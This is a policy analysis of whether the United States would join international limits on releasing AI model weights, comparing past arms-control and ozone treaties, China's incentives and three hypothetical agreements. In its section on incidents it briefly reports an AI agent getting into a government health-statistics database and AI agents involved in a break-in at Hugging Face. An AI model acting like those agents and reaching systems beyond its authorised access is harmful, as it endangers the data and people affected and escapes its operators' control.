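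Mahley also explained why regular inspections, which worked for chemical weapons, would fail for biological ones. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so inspectors can list the plants and visit them regularly. Almost any sizeable biological laboratory could be used for weapons, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands of relevant sites. By the same reasoning, a ban on publishing model weights would be easier to verify than a ban on either kind of weapon, but a duty to keep weights from leaking would be closer to the biological case.

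### Coordination without a treaty

The United States has also restricted technology without a binding agreement. In April 1987, it and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which now has 35 members. They follow common guidelines when deciding whether to export missiles, drones and their parts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*. The MTCR website calls the regime "an informal political understanding" that imposes no legally binding obligations. Each government makes its own licensing decisions, no inspectors check them, and members can keep their own missiles.

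This arrangement is easy to join and to loosen. In June 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which tracks the regime's activities, noted reports that the first Trump administration would reinterpret the guidelines so that American companies could sell more drones. The administration did so the following month without seeking permission from the Senate or the other members.

### Six conditions and the cases against them

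Together the cases suggest that the United States accepts a binding limit only if:

1. its main rival in the field accepts the same limit at about the same time;
2. it can detect a significant breach;
3. its armed forces keep the weapons and tools they say they need;
4. the companies most affected accept the rule;
5. American law or policy already restricts the same thing;
6. it has the right to leave.

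An agreement that the United States joined without one of these would count against that condition, and each has at least one such case.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts against the first condition. The United States joined in April 1997, but Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile, did not ratify until November. The Senate had considered requiring the United States to wait for Russia, but struck out that requirement along with four others that treaty supporters called "killers". Waiting would have gained the United States little, because it was already destroying its own chemical weapons. The Montreal Protocol also fits the condition poorly, because it gave developing countries, including China, ten extra years to comply. But those countries used few CFCs at the time, and the big producers in Europe and Japan faced the same limits as American producers. The condition probably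 matters most where a rival could gain a significant advantage by staying out, as China could with open-weight models.

The chemical convention also counts against the second condition. The Senate approved it despite recording concern about the intelligence agencies' "low level of confidence" in their ability to monitor compliance. It settled for regular briefings and a yearly report on each country of concern. This suggests the Senate will accept imperfect verification when the threat seems serious enough, although it asked for more with New START.

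A case against the third condition is harder to find. The INF Treaty comes closest, because the United States scrapped missiles it had only begun deploying in Europe in 1983. General Bernard Rogers, who had just retired as NATO's top commander, opposed the deal, but the serving chiefs supported it, so the case is weak. Military support also does not guarantee approval. The Senate rejected the test ban even though four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had endorsed it, according to International Information Programs' *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (1999).

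On the fourth condition, the CFC industry had said in 1986 that it could accept a limit on growth, but the Reagan administration then agreed to cut production by half. Ten days after the Senate's vote, DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont thus accepted a deep cut after the government had committed to one, partly because it was developing substitutes it could sell. Companies that publish model weights have no obvious substitute to sell, unless they switch to charging for access.

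The INF Treaty contradicts the fifth condition outright, since Congress had been paying for the missiles that the treaty abolished. But the condition fits private industry better, because a government can destroy its own weapons without restricting any company. American CFC producers expected restrictions at home, which gave them a reason to want their foreign competitors restricted too. The chemical convention also affected private companies, but it fits the condition only partly. An existing law required the army to destroy its stockpile, but Congress did not pass the law that applied the convention's inspections to private companies until October 1998, eighteen months after the United States had joined.

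The sixth condition has held in every arms and environmental agreement among these cases. The UN Charter, which the Senate approved by 89 votes to 2 in 1945, is an older exception that Finke cites as having no terms for leaving. The United States has used exit rights to leave both the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty. New START required three months' notice to withdraw. Finke proposes four months for an AI agreement, which would be shorter than the notice in most of the 86 agreements in one survey.

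Meeting most of these conditions has not always been enough. The Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty even though it allowed withdrawal, matched existing American policy, had military supporters and would have applied to Russia and China. Senators disagreed about whether small tests could be detected, and they voted largely along party lines, with only four Republicans in favour. The list of conditions also comes from a handful of cases, most of them about weapons that governments own, so it is more useful for finding an agreement's weak points than for predicting votes.

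### Whether China would accept a limit on release

The first condition depends on China. Its draft export controls and calls for oversight don't show whether it would agree, but its reasons for publishing models give some idea of what it would want in return.

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says China's strategy is open development and rapid deployment, partly because US controls keep it short of advanced chips. Cheung and Wang similarly write that leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage leaves them about two years behind the United States, and that open models help make up for it. Open models also give Chinese chipmakers a common set of models to design for. A limit on release would remove some of these benefits and leave the chip shortage in place.

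Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), written after China's main AI conference in July, found no sign that companies expected a limit on releasing model weights. Heads of Chinese laboratories said the government was not pressing them to close their models. They might not have been told of any plans to do so, or might have preferred not to tell foreign visitors. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reported that officials were discussing export limits that month, which would cover open-weight models and some unreleased models. Officials had also discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI a national security crime.

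These measures would give Beijing the legal powers it needs to limit releases. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, saw them as matching recent moves in Washington, with both governments treating their best models as strategic assets. The two countries could therefore have similar domestic restrictions before negotiating. American producers came to support the ozone treaty in roughly this way.

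Xi Jinping's July speech in Shanghai, which backed both open source and tighter control, allows for this. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that he called for laws, technological monitoring and emergency response systems to make AI more secure. It adds that "human control" of AI in China effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. A government seeking that control could easily stop a release at home, but it would be slow to let foreigners examine how it decided.

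China has accepted limits on technology before, usually in return for something. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after richer countries agreed to a fund to help developing countries pay for compliance. In 1992, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017), China agreed to adhere to the missile regime without becoming a member. In exchange, the United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies. It imposed new sanctions the following year over sales of missile technology to Pakistan.

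China's obvious request in a deal on model weights would be access to advanced chips. The United States has refused this kind of exchange before. The Senate ensured that the chemical convention left export controls intact, and Mahley complained in 2001 that some delegations wanted such controls dissolved once the biological protocol took effect. A president might still relax some chip rules informally as part of a wider trade bargain.

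China's government would probably not sign a binding treaty soon, particularly one that let foreign testers into Chinese companies. It might accept a parallel pledge with a high threshold, under which each government judged its own models. The best evidence of willingness would be a decision to stop a Chinese company from publishing a model because it was dangerous, not because it was valuable, but no such decision is public.

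### Three hypothetical agreements

The conditions can now be applied to three possible agreements:

- **A global ban run by the United Nations.** A new UN agency would set a capability threshold, and no one in any member country could publish a model that the agency had judged to be above it.
- **A reciprocal pledge.** The American and Chinese presidents would each promise to stop their own companies from publishing models above an agreed capability threshold, for as long as the other did the same. This would be a political commitment.
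- **Allied export rules.** The United States and its allies would require a licence to send the weights of advanced models to rival countries, under common guidelines like those for missiles.

| Condition | UN-run ban | US–China pledge | Allied export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rival accepts the same limit | Only if China joins | Yes | No |
| Breaches are detectable | Yes, except for disguised leaks | Yes, except for disguised leaks | Often not, since private transfers leave no public trace |
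| Armed forces keep what they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affected companies accept it | No | Closed developers might; open developers would object | Probably, if publication stays exempt |
| US law or policy points the same way | No | No | Yes for private transfers, no for publication |
| Right to leave | Depends on the text | Yes, at any time | Yes, at any time |

The UN-run ban does not score much worse than the pledge. None of the listed conditions concerns the forum, because past administrations did not object to the United Nations as such. Reagan, who generally opposed regulation, sent the Senate the Montreal Protocol, which was negotiated under UN auspices. But under that treaty each government restricts its own producers, and the chemical weapons inspectors can examine an American plant but cannot decide whether it may sell its products. An agency that ruled on individual AI models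 would have more direct power over American companies than either treaty allows.

The present administration would reject the ban, since it is almost exactly the "globalist scheme" that Trump condemned in September 2026. A Republican successor would very probably do the same. Even one who took Reagan's approach to the ozone layer would want national enforcement. A Democratic successor might join the talks but would be unlikely to get the Senate's approval. Ratification could take 16 Republican votes, three more than New START received even with military leaders' support. A Democrat could more easily pursue a version in which the United Nations only hosted the negotiations and governments applied the rule themselves.

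The reciprocal pledge would not need Senate approval, so Trump could make it at a summit. It ought to appeal to him because it would put little burden on the leading American companies and restrict mainly their Chinese competitors. However, it would contradict his policy of promoting American open models, and the companies behind the July open letter would fight it. He has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails. He is therefore unlikely to make such a pledge, though he would be more likely to if American testers found that a Chinese company was about to publish a model with alarming abilities.

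A Republican successor would have similar reasons for and against the pledge, and Vance would find it harder to make than most. But a Republican might have less trouble defending a deal with Beijing, much as Reagan could defend one with Moscow. Reagan's INF Treaty won 22 more Senate votes than Obama's New START. A Democratic successor would be the most likely to seek the pledge and to follow it with a law. Republicans would accuse a Democrat of trusting China, and the best answer would be that any breach of the pledge would be public.

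Allied export rules are the easiest for the United States to accept. They resemble Pax Silica and the Biden administration's withdrawn rule on exports of closed weights. Any of the three presidents could agree to allied rules that cover private transfers and theft of model weights.

A company that publishes weights on a public website makes them available to every rival at once, so an export rule meant to keep weights from rivals would have to stop American and European companies from publishing. Chinese companies, outside the agreement, could continue publishing and take over their users. The missile regime had less of this problem, because a country could refuse to sell missiles to one buyer and still sell them to others. The present administration and a Republican successor would almost certainly leave publication out of the rule. A Democratic president might include it for the most dangerous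 models, but would then have strong reason to bring China in, which would bring the arrangement closer to the reciprocal pledge.

### Whether a serious incident would change the answer

In September 2026, governments were still dealing with the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation reported that, on the day of the Security Council meeting on AI risk, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government database of health statistics. If incidents alone could change American policy on international rules, that month was a likely time for a change.

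The policy changed only in part. The administration agreed to the incident channel with China and signed voluntary commitments with AI companies, but Trump and Kratsios did not soften their opposition to global governance of AI. The Center on International Cooperation describes the result as a narrow deal on incidents alongside coalitions of like-minded states and a slower UN process. The break-in may not have produced the channel, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May, two months earlier, to hold talks on AI. But the break-in probably made it seem more urgent for the two countries to warn each other about accidents.

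The break-in was also poor evidence for limiting the release of model weights. The agents ran on a closed developer's systems, so the natural lesson was to watch such companies more closely. The testing framework that followed in August exempted open-weight models.

Earlier shocks have had mixed effects. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to the hotline within eight months and a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground within ten, which the Senate approved by 80 votes to 19. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. But the anthrax letters sent to American senators and journalists in the autumn of 2001 did not change the Bush administration's position on the biological weapons protocol, which it had rejected only weeks earlier. That December, the administration proposed ending the negotiations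 altogether. When senators approved the chemical weapons convention, they used the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway as an argument against relying on it, attaching a finding that the convention would not have prevented the attack.

In the cases that led to treaties, governments already had a workable remedy when the shock made it urgent. The missile crisis followed years of talks about a test ban, and American regulators had been restricting CFCs since the 1970s. After the anthrax letters, however, officials still believed that inspections could not find biological weapons, so the increased fear gave them no further reason to accept inspections.

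An attack by criminals using a downloaded model would test the policy on open weights much more directly than the break-in did, because no company could switch the model off. The response would probably depend on where the model came from. If it were Chinese, Washington would be more likely to start with sanctions, tighter chip controls and a ban on using Chinese models than with an offer to negotiate. If it were American, Congress would be under pressure to require approval before developers publish model weights. American developers would then be restricted at home while competing with unrestricted foreign developers, as CFC producers were in 1987, and they might ask for a treaty themselves.
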